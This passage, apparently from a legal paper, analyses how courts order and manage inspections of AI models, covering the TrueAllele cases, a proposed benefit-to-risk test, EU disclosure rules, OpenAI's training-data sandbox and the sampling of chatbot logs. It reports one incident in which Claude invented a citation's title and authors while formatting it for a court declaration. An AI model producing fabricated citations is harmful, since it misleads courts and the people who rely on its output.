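In State v. Pickett, a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code in 2021, with conditions to protect it. The court found that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that Perlin had written six of the seven that were peer-reviewed. All the studies were older than the version used in the case. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence see the code, but only under video surveillance at the prosecutor's office, with handwritten notes and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms would make meaningful review impossible.

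Pickett's lawyers had to justify access to TrueAllele's code without having seen it, so they cited evidence about FST, a program that used a similar method. After a federal court ordered disclosure of FST's code in 2016, reviewers discovered that the program left out some of the DNA data. Its documentation did not reveal this omission, which was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The discovery gave the New Jersey court a concrete reason to think that reading TrueAllele's code could reveal something that studies had missed. Pickett's lawyers could make this argument only because the federal court had ordered access without such an example.

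Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the two sides disputed access to TrueAllele's code. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. Under the Frye standard for scientific evidence, which depends on whether experts generally accept a method, courts refused in 12 of 13 cases. Under the Daubert standard, which also takes account of a method's testability and error rate, they refused in three of four. Courts in Georgia and Virginia, which use their own standards, refused in six of seven.

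Cen and colleagues conclude that the standard makes little difference. Four Daubert cases are too few to establish that, especially as the only federal one had the opposite outcome. The 21 refusals were also not all independent, because later courts relied on earlier rulings. The Pickett court called the accumulated rulings a "house of cards". All three orders for disclosure are fairly recent, and in each case the defence argued that independent reviewers had found errors in comparable software, so courts may be growing more willing to order access.

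### From criminal cases to civil ones

The TrueAllele count is a poor guide to how often civil courts will allow someone to examine an AI model. The criminal courts were mostly deciding whether a scientific method was reliable enough to use at trial, and in Chubbs the defence had to show a particular need for the code. The civil rule is broader and lets a claimant get relevant evidence unless it is privileged or disproportionate. The TrueAllele code also belonged to a company outside the case, whereas an AI developer is often the defendant. These differences favour the civil claimant, but a criminal defendant may lose his liberty, which is a stronger reason for access than most civil claimants have.

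An examiner also learns less from a language model's source code than from TrueAllele's. Programmers wrote the steps TrueAllele follows, but a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which nobody wrote by hand. A claimant therefore usually learns more by querying the model than by reading its code. A court might allow her the queries even if it would refuse her the code.

Civil courts have granted some requests to inspect automated tools and refused others. In K.W. v. Armstrong, disabled people in Idaho sued after a state tool cut their care budgets. They obtained its training data, the weight it gave each variable, and its inputs and outputs for each person. But the tool was simple and the state had built it. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over a tool that predicts how much care patients need after leaving hospital, the court refused access to data, rules, source code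 and medical guidelines, but granted the plaintiffs' other requests, including those for documents about how the tool works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions.

The arguments in the TrueAllele cases apply to AI audits better than the results do. AI developers can point to their technical papers and safety tests, as Cybergenetics pointed to its manuals and studies. A judge should then ask whether the tests covered the version in dispute and whether anyone independent ran them. Both points weakened the prosecution's evidence in Pickett, and the version tested matters even more for a model that its developer updates every few months.

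### A three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use, without new rules, in disputes over access to AI systems. They compare it to Zubulake, in which a judge organised existing principles into a list that other courts could reuse.

1. Asymmetry. The judge compares what each side has in the way of models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her case, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.
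2. Justified access. The judge identifies the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of her cause of action, meaning the things the law requires her to prove. This is the baseline. Her request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
3. Alternatives. The developer may offer something else, such as a search in place of a whole dataset, or testing in a secure environment. It may even let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from the missing evidence. The alternative must be functionally equivalent for what the claimant wants to prove, and it must not lower the ratio from the second step.

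In symbols, the second step is

*B*(request) / *R*(request) ≥ *B*(baseline) / *R*(baseline)

where *B* is the benefit to the claimant and *R* is the risk to the developer. The risk takes account of both the size of a possible loss and its likelihood.

Cen and colleagues give several reasons for using minimal access as the baseline. The law already accepts the cause of action as a legitimate basis for a claim, so it is a stable reference point for discrimination, copyright or any other kind of case. Claimants are guaranteed some access, because a request for the baseline always passes the second step. Asking for more usually raises the risk along with the benefit, which discourages fishing expeditions. They leave out a separate exception for business secrets because they fear it would apply so often that it would defeat the rule. Instead, they count secrecy as part of the risk, and the developer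 can protect it further by proposing alternatives.

The second half of the first step should be read generously. The judge doesn't yet know whether the claim is true, and no amount of access can prove a false one, so she can only consider whether the developer's resources would be enough to prove the claim if it were true. Even a failed examination can be useful evidence. In Houston, teachers challenged a secret formula that the school district used to rate and dismiss them. Their expert had far more access than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce the scores. That supported their argument that they had no meaningful way to check the ratings, and the district agreed in a settlement to stop dismissing teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

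### The publisher's request

Cen and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical publisher that has saved several replies in which a language model reproduced large parts of its paywalled articles. The developer answers that the model never copied the articles and was only predicting ordinary journalistic phrases from similar reporting.

The publisher passes the first step because it has only the articles and a few replies, while the developer has nearly all the other evidence that could settle the matter.

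At the second step, the baseline is enough query access to reproduce articles systematically, including some that were not in the original complaint. The publisher may also want a search of the training data. According to the paper, that request might pass because a search reveals very little of a collection equivalent to a billion books. A request for user logs without names, to show how widely the model had spread the articles or whether readers used it as a substitute, might also pass. A request for a full copy of the training data or the weights would probably fail.

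The publisher might also ask to query older models. If models released before an article appeared can't reproduce it, but later ones of similar size can, ordinary prediction is a much less convincing explanation. The developer might reply that it has retired the older models and that running them again would be very expensive. It could offer instead to search its training data for the publisher's web addresses or for exact sequences of words.

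Whether the search is an adequate substitute depends on what the publisher wants to prove. A match is more direct evidence that the developer copied an article than a comparison between models would be. But finding no match proves less, because the search could miss an article that another site had paraphrased or republished in part. The search also can't show how often the model reproduces articles for users, so the publisher would still need the queries for that.

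### Problems with the ratio

Suppose the judge values the benefit of baseline access at 10 and its risk at 2, for a ratio of 5. The publisher's full request has a benefit of 40 and a risk of 10, for a ratio of 4. The request fails because its ratio is lower, even though its benefit exceeds its risk by 30, compared with 8 for the baseline.

The answer may change if the judge takes the request apart.

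| Part of the request | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries (the baseline) | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Search of the training data | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| User logs | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Everything together | 40 | 10 | 4 |

The queries and the search are proportionate, and only the request for the logs is disproportionate. A claimant should therefore request each one separately, and if the claimant doesn't, the judge should separate them.

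A more serious problem arises when the baseline is very safe. Anyone can already query a commercial model, so the risk of letting the publisher query it might be 0.1 instead of 2. The baseline ratio then rises to 100, and the search fails because its ratio is only 6, though it is as useful and as risky as before. A judge could avoid this by comparing the extra benefit of each addition with its extra risk. She would still need some limit based on necessity, because the claimant gets the benefit while the developer bears the risk.

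The definition of benefit also causes problems. Cen and colleagues define it as what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access herself. They leave out her chance of proving the claim, because nobody can know that before the case is decided. Suppose a publisher could buy enough queries for $500,000, at an expected loss to the developer of $50,000. The ratio of benefit to expected loss would be 10. Training an equivalent model might cost $200 million. If handing over the weights carried a 2% chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss would be $10 million and the ratio 20. The request for the weights would pass, even if the queries were better evidence. The developer couldn't offer the queries as an alternative either, because that would lower the ratio from 20 to 10.

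The paper predicts that a request for the weights will fail, which suggests that it also considers how useful the evidence would be. Judges would do better to define benefit as the usefulness of the evidence, because Rule 26(b)(1) already requires them to estimate its importance before they know how the case will end.

The order of the steps can also hurt a claimant, because courts consider safeguards only at the third step. Her request may fail at the second because of a risk that a secure room would have removed. If the room cut the risk of the publisher's full request from 10 to 5, the ratio would rise from 4 to 8. She can avoid this problem by including safeguards in her original request.

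Cen and colleagues allow measurements in any consistent units, including money, but do not say who should make them. As in a voluntary audit, the developer has a reason to exaggerate the risk of a large request. It also benefits from insisting that baseline access is safe, because this raises the ratio that any larger request must meet. This gives it a reason to provide baseline access without objecting.

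A judge could appoint a neutral expert, but the expert's estimates would still be rough. If the risk of the full request is 10, give or take 3, its ratio could be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.7, a range that includes the baseline of 5. The test is therefore more useful as a list of things to compare than as a calculation. To apply it, the judge must establish the minimum the claimant needs, and a developer that objects must propose an alternative that would work equally well.

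### Disclosure in the European Union

Many European countries have no equivalent of American discovery. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's Product Liability Directive, gives people harmed by defective products a narrower right to evidence. It treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

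Under Article 9, the claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. To set this limit, the court considers the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and pays particular attention to confidential information and trade secrets. It can order measures to keep such information confidential. It can also require the defendant to present evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The defendant can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs that evidence to answer the claim.

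If a chatbot told a man to stop taking his heart medicine and he fell ill, his saved conversation and a letter from his doctor might make his claim plausible. The developer would probably have to disclose its record of the conversation, the instructions the chatbot was following, and any tests of its medical advice. A request for other users' conversations would raise privacy concerns, and he would struggle to show that he needed the model's weights. Article 9 has no list of factors like the American one, so courts in different countries may disagree about what must be disclosed.

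The directive also penalises defendants who withhold evidence. Under Article 10, if a defendant fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. An American judge can impose a similar penalty under Rule 37 but has more discretion. A developer could accept the presumption to keep a secret, much as it could accept an unfavourable conclusion under the test that Cen and colleagues propose. That might be sensible in a single claim for €50,000, but less so if thousands of other users could bring the same claim.

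Article 10 also helps claimants when disclosure isn't enough. The court must presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A claimant can therefore win without anyone fully explaining what happened inside the model. This reduces the circular problem but doesn't remove it, because the claimant still needs some evidence to make the claim plausible.

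The right covers far fewer disputes than Rule 26. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. The right would not cover the publisher's copyright claim or the travel agency's lost bookings. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Someone harmed by an older model would have to rely on the previous directive, from 1985, and on national rules of evidence.

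## Managing an AI inspection through the court

Once American judges decide that an inspection is proportionate, they use case management to organise it so that it produces usable evidence. Case management includes conferences, deadlines, staged orders and limits on what each side may request. No federal rule deals specifically with inspecting an AI model, so judges adapt rules written for documents, emails and source code.

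### Planning and deadlines

Rule 26(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the two sides' lawyers to confer before discovery starts, at least 21 days before the judge's scheduling conference. They discuss what evidence they need, how to preserve it and whether to gather it in stages, then send the judge a plan. In an AI case, they should also find out which versions of the model still exist, what the developer deletes automatically, and what tools it has for searching its data. Lawyers often can't answer these questions, so each side should bring an engineer. Half a day of two engineers' time might cost $3,000, which is worth paying in almost any case where someone wants to examine a model.

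The judge then issues a scheduling order under Rule 16, with deadlines for finishing discovery and filing motions. She can also require a conference with the court before either side files a discovery motion. Every ordinary case gets such an order. But a detailed timetable, with separate dates for installing software, running a first search and reporting the results, is worth negotiating only when one step depends on another.

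Deadlines can also encourage delay, because a party that holds back evidence until discovery closes may never have to produce it. The order should therefore extend the inspection by any time the requesting party loses through the producing party's fault.

Rule 16.1, in force since December 2025, encourages judges to hold an early management conference when a judicial panel combines related lawsuits from several courts. It took effect too late for the copyright cases against OpenAI, which the panel had already combined in New York.

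### Preserving models and logs

Parties must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. If a party loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, Rule 37(e) lets the judge order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable.

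Storing a model costs little. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. The developer should also keep the software that runs the model, its standing instructions, its filters and its settings, because the weights alone may not reproduce what users saw. A judge should usually order the developer to preserve all of this at the start of a case, since an updated model may behave differently and retraining the old one would be far too expensive.

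Preserving user conversations is much harder to justify because it affects people outside the lawsuit. On 13 May 2025, in the newspapers' case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs users had asked it to delete. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered most individual ChatGPT accounts and many business customers who queried the models directly, but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

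The newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI (2025) objected that nobody had produced evidence of this, that compliance would take months of engineering, and that it had already offered a sample from the tens of billions of conversations it kept. District Judge Sidney Stein left the preservation order in place in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports. OpenAI's obligation ended on 9 October, with some exceptions.

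The order was so broad partly because OpenAI had told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that referred to the newspapers' work. If it could have picked those out, a much narrower order would have been enough.

A blanket preservation order is easiest to defend for a few weeks, while the parties test whether deleted conversations differ from the rest. OpenAI normally holds deleted conversations for up to 30 days, so an expert could compare a random sample of them with a sample of those it keeps. If newspaper articles appear equally often in both samples, the kept conversations are enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces the articles. The court ordered sampling of OpenAI's 30-day records, but the results are hidden in the public filing.

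### What "Claude" meant

The definitions in a discovery request can affect its cost as much as the questions do. When the music publishers sued Anthropic, they asked for documents about "Claude", going back as far as 2020. Anthropic objected that their definition of Claude covered irrelevant technology and that some of the period was before the company existed. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled on both objections in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Dispute* (2024). For discovery, "Claude" would mean:

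1. any model from before the release of Claude 1 that had the publishers' lyrics in its training data and that Anthropic used to train a public Claude model
2. the public models Claude 1, Claude 2, Claude 2.1, the Claude 3 family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet
3. any other model that had the lyrics in its training data and that Anthropic was using to train Claude models it had not yet released

Van Keulen started from the complaint, which accused Anthropic of building Claude with unauthorised copies of lyrics. A prototype trained on those lyrics and used to develop Claude was therefore relevant, even if no customer ever saw it, and models still in development were covered for the same reason. But a prototype not trained on the lyrics, or one that contributed nothing to Claude, fell outside the definition.

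Other companies' products that run on Claude did not count as Claude either, but the publishers could ask about uses of Claude through those products, because lyrics could also reach the public that way.

Anthropic wanted to exclude documents from before 2022, but she refused because age alone doesn't make a document irrelevant. She also rejected Anthropic's argument about burden as premature. Anthropic could object to an individual request as too burdensome, but only after evaluating in good faith what it would take to comply.

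The definition spared Anthropic from searching its records on unrelated research models and gave the publishers a list of products that nobody could dispute. It took one hearing and a three-page order. Defining the product this way is worth doing whenever its name covers many systems, since otherwise the two sides will have the same argument over every request.

The definition has two weaknesses. Anthropic knows best which unreleased models had lyrics in their training data, so the publishers need some way to check its answer. The definition also leaves out unreleased models trained without the lyrics, which could have been a useful comparison. If such a model produces the same lines as Claude, it may have learned them from quotations elsewhere or predicted them from common phrases. A judge who adopts such a definition should let either side ask for a named exception.

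### Inspection in stages, behind closed doors

Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronic information. The committee that added testing and sampling in 2006 warned that the change did not create a routine right of direct access to an opponent's computer systems. A judge can reduce the intrusion by ordering the inspection in stages, as the two sides can agree to in a voluntary audit. But if the whole search would cost $8,000 and arguing about a second stage would cost $5,000, the parties should do the whole search at once.

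A protective order under Rule 26(c) controls who can see the material and what they can do with it. Almost every AI inspection needs one, because a developer will resist showing anything valuable without it. The Northern District of California has a model order for source code in patent cases, under which the opponent's experts read the code on a secured computer with no internet connection and may print only limited portions. That arrangement suits a program of a few thousand pages, but not a training dataset of trillions of words, which experts can examine only by running their own software on powerful machines.

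### Searching OpenAI's training data

The newspapers' case against OpenAI shows what can go wrong with such an inspection. In February 2024, The New York Times asked OpenAI for documents about the use of its articles in training. OpenAI offered to let it inspect the data under rules the two sides would negotiate. In September, OpenAI's lawyer told Judge Wang that the company had no tools to search the data efficiently. Wang asked why it would be more practical for the newspapers to search it, then ordered the inspection on the terms OpenAI had proposed.

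OpenAI set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment that the newspapers' experts could use only from a room in San Francisco. It consisted of two virtual machines, which are separate computers simulated within a larger system. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say that the experts had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of the experts' software and shut down searches that were still running. OpenAI said, as noted earlier, that it had installed hundreds of tools and provided support on call.

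In November 2024, the newspapers lost all their programs and search results on one of the two machines, after spending more than 150 hours on the work. They said OpenAI's engineers had erased them. According to Cen and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the loss to improper handling of the sandbox. The newspapers said the recovered data was too unreliable to show where OpenAI had used their articles.

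An automatic record of every command would probably have settled who was responsible, and a nightly backup of the search results would have made the question almost irrelevant. The backup would have cost very little, while redoing just a third of the work at $500 an hour would cost $25,000.

The newspapers then argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidelines American judges often cite, says that the party producing electronic evidence is generally best placed to choose how to find it. Companies normally use that principle to stop opponents from dictating their search methods, but here the newspapers used the same reasoning to argue that OpenAI should do the searching.

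They also sent OpenAI requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million of them and refused to answer before the two sides had discussed narrowing them. Asking whether each of 10 million articles was in each of 50 datasets, for example, could produce that many requests. The number of requests is a poor measure of the burden, because a single automated search could answer them all and the burden depends on the cost of that search.

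After several months of negotiation, OpenAI accepted more responsibility for the search and the newspapers had to narrow their requests. The parties agreed on two ways to search the training data, one using the newspapers' web addresses and the other using six-word sequences from their articles.

Each method finds some copies that the other misses. The search for web addresses misses articles that another site republished or that OpenAI stored without their addresses, but the six-word search should find many of these. Neither method is likely to find a paraphrase on another site or a quotation shorter than six words.

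Light editing can defeat the six-word search, because changing every sixth word leaves no original six-word sequence intact. If an editor changes 30% of the words at random, any given sequence has about a 12% chance of surviving (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12), and a search for ten separate sequences has about a 71% chance of finding at least one. Searching for more sequences finds more copies but also produces more false matches, because many unrelated articles contain phrases such as "according to people familiar with the".

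A match also shows only that the text is in a dataset. To prove that a particular model was trained on it, the newspapers would need records of which datasets OpenAI used for that model.

### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that the company had been able to search its data all along. They relied mainly on testimony about Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on stopping its models from reproducing copyrighted text. According to the motion, the project included tools for finding the newspapers' articles in the training data and, by June 2023, a searchable collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed.

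The newspapers first saw the word "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. They asked about it in February 2025 but did not get full testimony until April 2026, about six weeks after the deadline for gathering facts. Wang had found in March that OpenAI's designated witness was not properly prepared for his first deposition (sworn interview), according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). She also ordered OpenAI to produce the 78 million conversations and another 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off a decision on an earlier request for sanctions.

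In May, OpenAI said the 78 million conversations had been available on the training-data machine since April 2025. The newspapers replied that this made no sense, because OpenAI had spent months opposing their release. If OpenAI was right, the newspapers had access for a year to evidence they were trying to obtain. A list of the machine's contents would have prevented this confusion.

The newspapers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, including some that the parties had chosen for a sample of 20 million. They want the court to:

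- stop OpenAI from relying on that sample
- find that ChatGPT's logs show, or would have shown, substantial and systematic copying of their work
- stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise
- tell the jury that these findings are binding
- make OpenAI pay the lawyers' and experts' costs of getting the evidence, including their time in the sandbox

In August, OpenAI argued that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It accused the newspapers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). The court appears not to have ruled on the sanctions motion by 2 November, when the case was awaiting a decision on summary judgment,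 a ruling without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The motion gives only one side's account, and the public version redacts much of the key testimony. The dispute may depend partly on what each side meant by "search". OpenAI told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different question, but one "closely related to the questions the plaintiffs really want answered". A tool that checks a model's replies for copied text may not be able to search an entire training dataset for millions of articles, but it might have helped, and a judge would want to know about it before sending experts to San Francisco. In September 2024, Wang could have required an engineer to state under oath whether anyone at OpenAI had searched any of this data for the newspapers' articles, for any purpose.

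The requested sanctions differ greatly in severity. Payment for time wasted in the sandbox would compensate the newspapers for a measurable cost. A binding finding of systematic copying would decide one of the main factual disputes without a trial, so it needs much stronger proof of misconduct.

### Neutral experts

A judge who can't assess such claims herself can get help in two ways. Under Rule 53, she can appoint a special master to supervise discovery if the available judges can't deal with the disputes effectively and in time. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, she can appoint an expert who reports findings to both sides. Either side can question the expert under oath, and the judge decides how the parties split the expert's fee.

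A master suits a case with frequent disputes that need quick rulings. An expert is better for a single technical question, such as whether an existing tool could search a dataset. Either may not be worth the cost in a small case. A master can also add another round of argument, since the losing side can object to her decisions and ask the judge to consider the matter from scratch.

Even an expensive expert would probably have been good value for the newspapers. Their sanctions motion followed at least 14 other motions and 11 hearings, by their count. The Times alone had spent over $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity, according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). An expert charging $800 an hour could have spent 50 hours with OpenAI's engineers in 2024 for $40,000.

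### A model inspection protocol

The following protocol and case are invented. Newspapers are suing Larch, the developer of Larch-4, and want to search its training data and query two retired models.

1. Declaration: Before the inspection, a Larch engineer states under oath which datasets and model versions exist, which ones Larch has deleted, and every tool Larch has used to search them for any purpose.
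2. Environment: Larch provides two machines that the newspapers' experts can use from a secure room in their own lawyers' city. Larch lists everything on the machines and guarantees at least 500 model queries a minute. It supplies each model's original instructions, filters and settings, and a digital fingerprint of the weights that would reveal any later change.
3. Tools: The newspapers name their software 14 days ahead. Larch installs it or gives a reason for refusing within five days. Both sides then test the search on 200 edited articles that they have added to a copy of the data.
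4. Backups: The system copies all programs and results every night to storage that neither side can erase alone. Larch gives 24 hours' notice of maintenance. Whoever causes a loss pays for redoing the work.
5. Query logging: The system records every command, with the user and time. The record stays sealed unless the judge opens it to resolve a dispute. Larch can monitor only errors and machine load.
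6. Security: The machines have no internet access. Only named experts may use them, and Larch has seven days to object to a name. Nobody may copy the weights or the full dataset.
7. What leaves the room: The experts may take counts, model replies, and matching passages with up to 50 words of context. An outside reviewer removes personal details within three working days and lists anything she withholds.
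8. Disputes: The lawyers confer within two working days. If they can't agree, each side sends the judge one page and she holds a call within five more working days. Larch adds any time lost through its own fault to the inspection.
9. Review: After ten working days of searching, both sides report the results and costs to the judge, who decides whether to stop, continue or change the method.

The sealed record in clause 5 is a compromise. If Larch could read the newspapers' queries, it would learn their lawyers' strategy, as the music publishers feared would happen in their dispute with Anthropic. If there were no record, nobody could establish who deleted a file.

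The 200 edited articles measure how much the search misses. Suppose it finds 150 of them, or 75%, and then finds 30,000 genuine copies in the real data. The true number would be about 40,000, with a range of roughly 37,000 to 43,000 from sampling error alone. This estimate holds only if the test articles resemble the real copies, so the two sides should agree on how heavily to edit them.

### The limits of active management

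A judge who manages an inspection closely may still depend on what the developer tells her. Wang questioned the sandbox plan at the start, but she had no independent way to check what OpenAI could search. Cen and colleagues warn that developers can exploit courts' lack of technical knowledge when they claim that access is infeasible. Sworn declarations help because a false one has consequences, but an engineer may answer accurately about her own team and not know about a tool another team built.

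Supervision also takes time. The newspapers waited 26 months from their first requests to the testimony about Project Giraffe. Each new stage gives the parties more to argue about, which favours the side with more money for lawyers. A small publisher might have given up long before the second deposition. In a case worth $200,000, a judge might do better to order one fixed search, accept that it will miss some copies, and go to trial.

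Judges usually want to narrow requests early, when the requesting party knows least about what exists, so an early limit may exclude relevant material. Van Keulen reduced this risk by refusing to rule out everything from before 2022, though she let Anthropic renew that objection against a particular request. A judge can reduce the risk further by recording the facts behind each limit. If she allows only a small search because the developer says it has no search tool, she should state that reason in the order, so that the requesting party can reopen the limit if a tool is later found.

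Finally, a limit may just move a burden to someone else. The sandbox spared OpenAI the work of searching but left the newspapers to do it on an unfamiliar system. The preservation order protected the newspapers' evidence but burdened ChatGPT users, who weren't parties to the case and whose deleted conversations might include medical or financial details. A judge considering such an order should ask who will bear the burden and, if those people aren't parties, hear from someone who can speak for them.

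## Using samples to limit the disclosure of AI records

A court can protect the privacy of most of a chatbot's users by ordering the developer to hand over a random sample of their conversations instead of all of them. Developers store hundreds of millions or even billions of conversations, and nearly all of these are irrelevant to any particular dispute. A sample is usually enough to estimate how often a chatbot does something.

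Every record has the same chance of entering a random sample, so the share of relevant records in a large sample will usually be close to their share of the whole collection. The precision of this estimate depends little on the size of the collection, and a sample of a million records gives about as precise an estimate for a collection of 100 million as for one of 10 billion.

### The sample-size formula

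For a rare event, the number of records required is

*n* = *z*²(1 − *p*) / (*e*²*p*)

where *p* is the expected rate, *e* is the relative margin of error (the uncertainty as a share of the rate itself), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At that confidence level, about 19 in 20 samples would give an estimate within the margin.

Suppose a court expects 0.006% of conversations to involve song lyrics, or 6 in 100,000, and accepts a margin of error of 25% of that rate. Then *z*² is about 3.84 and (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 16,666, so their product is about 64,000. Dividing by *e*², or 0.0625, gives a sample of about 1,024,000 records. The estimate would be 0.006%, plus or minus 0.0015 percentage points.

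For rare events, the margin is roughly 1.96/√*k*, where *k* is the number of relevant records the sample is expected to contain, about 60 here. Halving the margin takes four times as many records.

The formula requires a guess at the rate that the sample is meant to measure. If lyrics are ten times rarer than expected, the sample will contain only about six relevant records and the margin will be about 80%. A small pilot sample reduces this risk. The margin also covers only random sampling error. If the software that looks for lyrics misses a quarter of them, the estimate will be about a quarter too low, however large the sample.

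### Concord v. Anthropic

The music publishers suing Anthropic wanted evidence from six months of Claude conversations from September 2023 to March 2024. By March 2025, both sides agreed that Claude's typical uses could be relevant, but searching the whole dataset was technically infeasible. *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), issued by Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample instead.

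She let the two sides decide the size of the sample but required it to include conversations from before and after the lawsuit began, with each reply attached to its prompt. If they couldn't agree on the details, each could submit one expert declaration of up to 10 pages. She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six-month dataset. Without that rule, Anthropic could have supplied the sample and then used that argument to attack any conclusion the publishers drew from it.

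Concord Music Group and Anthropic could not agree on the sample size. Their *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) sets out both proposals, which used the same expected rate of 0.006% but very different margins of error.

| | Prompt-reply pairs | Relative margin | Relevant pairs expected | Range around 0.006% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' request | 24.5 million | 5% | 1,470 | 0.0057% to 0.0063% |
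| Anthropic's offer | 1 million | 25% | 60 | 0.0045% to 0.0075% |
| Court's order | 5 million | 11.3% | 300 | 0.0053% to 0.0067% |

The publishers' stated inputs actually give a sample of 25.6 million records. Their expert may have used an unrounded rate of about 0.00627%, or he may have corrected for the size of the dataset, because a sample can be slightly smaller when it is a noticeable share of the whole. That correction would give 24.5 million if the dataset held about 570 million records. The court sealed the dataset's true size, but *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (Chen, 2025) puts it in the hundreds of millions.

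The publishers argued that they wanted to study many kinds of conversation, some much rarer than others. Anthropic answered that the publishers couldn't accuse Claude of infringement on a massive scale and then treat requests for lyrics as rare events, like lightning strikes. Anthropic was right that a million records would give a usable overall rate, but for a kind of conversation ten times rarer than requests for lyrics, its sample would contain about six examples, compared with about 30 in the court's sample and about 147 in the publishers'.

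Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, defended the 25% margin as widely accepted for very rare events. One of her supporting citations had a made-up title and listed two authors who had never worked together. Anthropic's lawyer called this an honest mistake and admitted that Claude had invented the details while formatting the citation. The link led to a real article, which a person had found through a Google search, but a manual check had missed the false title and authors.

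Van Keulen called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She struck the paragraph that relied on the article, and wrote that the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration and was a factor in her decision. The error didn't affect Chen's arithmetic, which anyone can check. But choosing an acceptable margin requires judgment, so van Keulen had to decide how far to trust Chen.

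At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins of error from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the sample at 5 million pairs, with a margin of 11.3%, near the more precise end of the range that both experts accepted. Because 11.3% is not a round figure, Judge van Keulen probably chose the number of records first and then calculated the margin. She let Anthropic mark every conversation "Confidential" because reviewing and redacting each one would have been impractical.

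### Sampling deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI soon borrowed the Concord formula for its dispute with the newspapers. In June 2025, it drafted a protocol to test whether deleted conversations differed from the rest, a suspicion that had led to the court's preservation order. Under this draft, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), OpenAI would take two random samples of 5 million records from the same month. The test sample would come from all conversations, while the control sample would exclude temporary chats and those that users had deleted.

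OpenAI would search the prompts in both samples for the newspapers' names, their web addresses and the word "paywall", then give the newspapers only the number of matches. Nobody outside the company would read a conversation. If the newspapers found no material difference between the samples, the preservation order would end.

This would protect privacy well, but the comparison is weak because the test sample also contains conversations that users kept. Suppose users delete 10% of their conversations, and the search terms appear in 0.006% of those they keep and 0.012% of those they delete. The control sample would contain about 300 matches and the test sample about 330, a difference that chance could easily produce. If OpenAI instead compared 5 million deleted conversations with 5 million kept ones, it would find about 600 matches in the first group and 300 in the second.

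### The 20 million conversations

The newspapers also wanted a sample from OpenAI's long-term storage to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI compresses old conversations and says it can't search their contents without unpacking them first. In May 2025, the newspapers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The newspapers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million.

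The newspapers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which gives the following numbers.

| Sample | Relevant at 0.001% | Margin | Relevant at 0.006% | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50 | 28% | 300 | 11% |
| 20 million | 200 | 14% | 1,200 | 6% |
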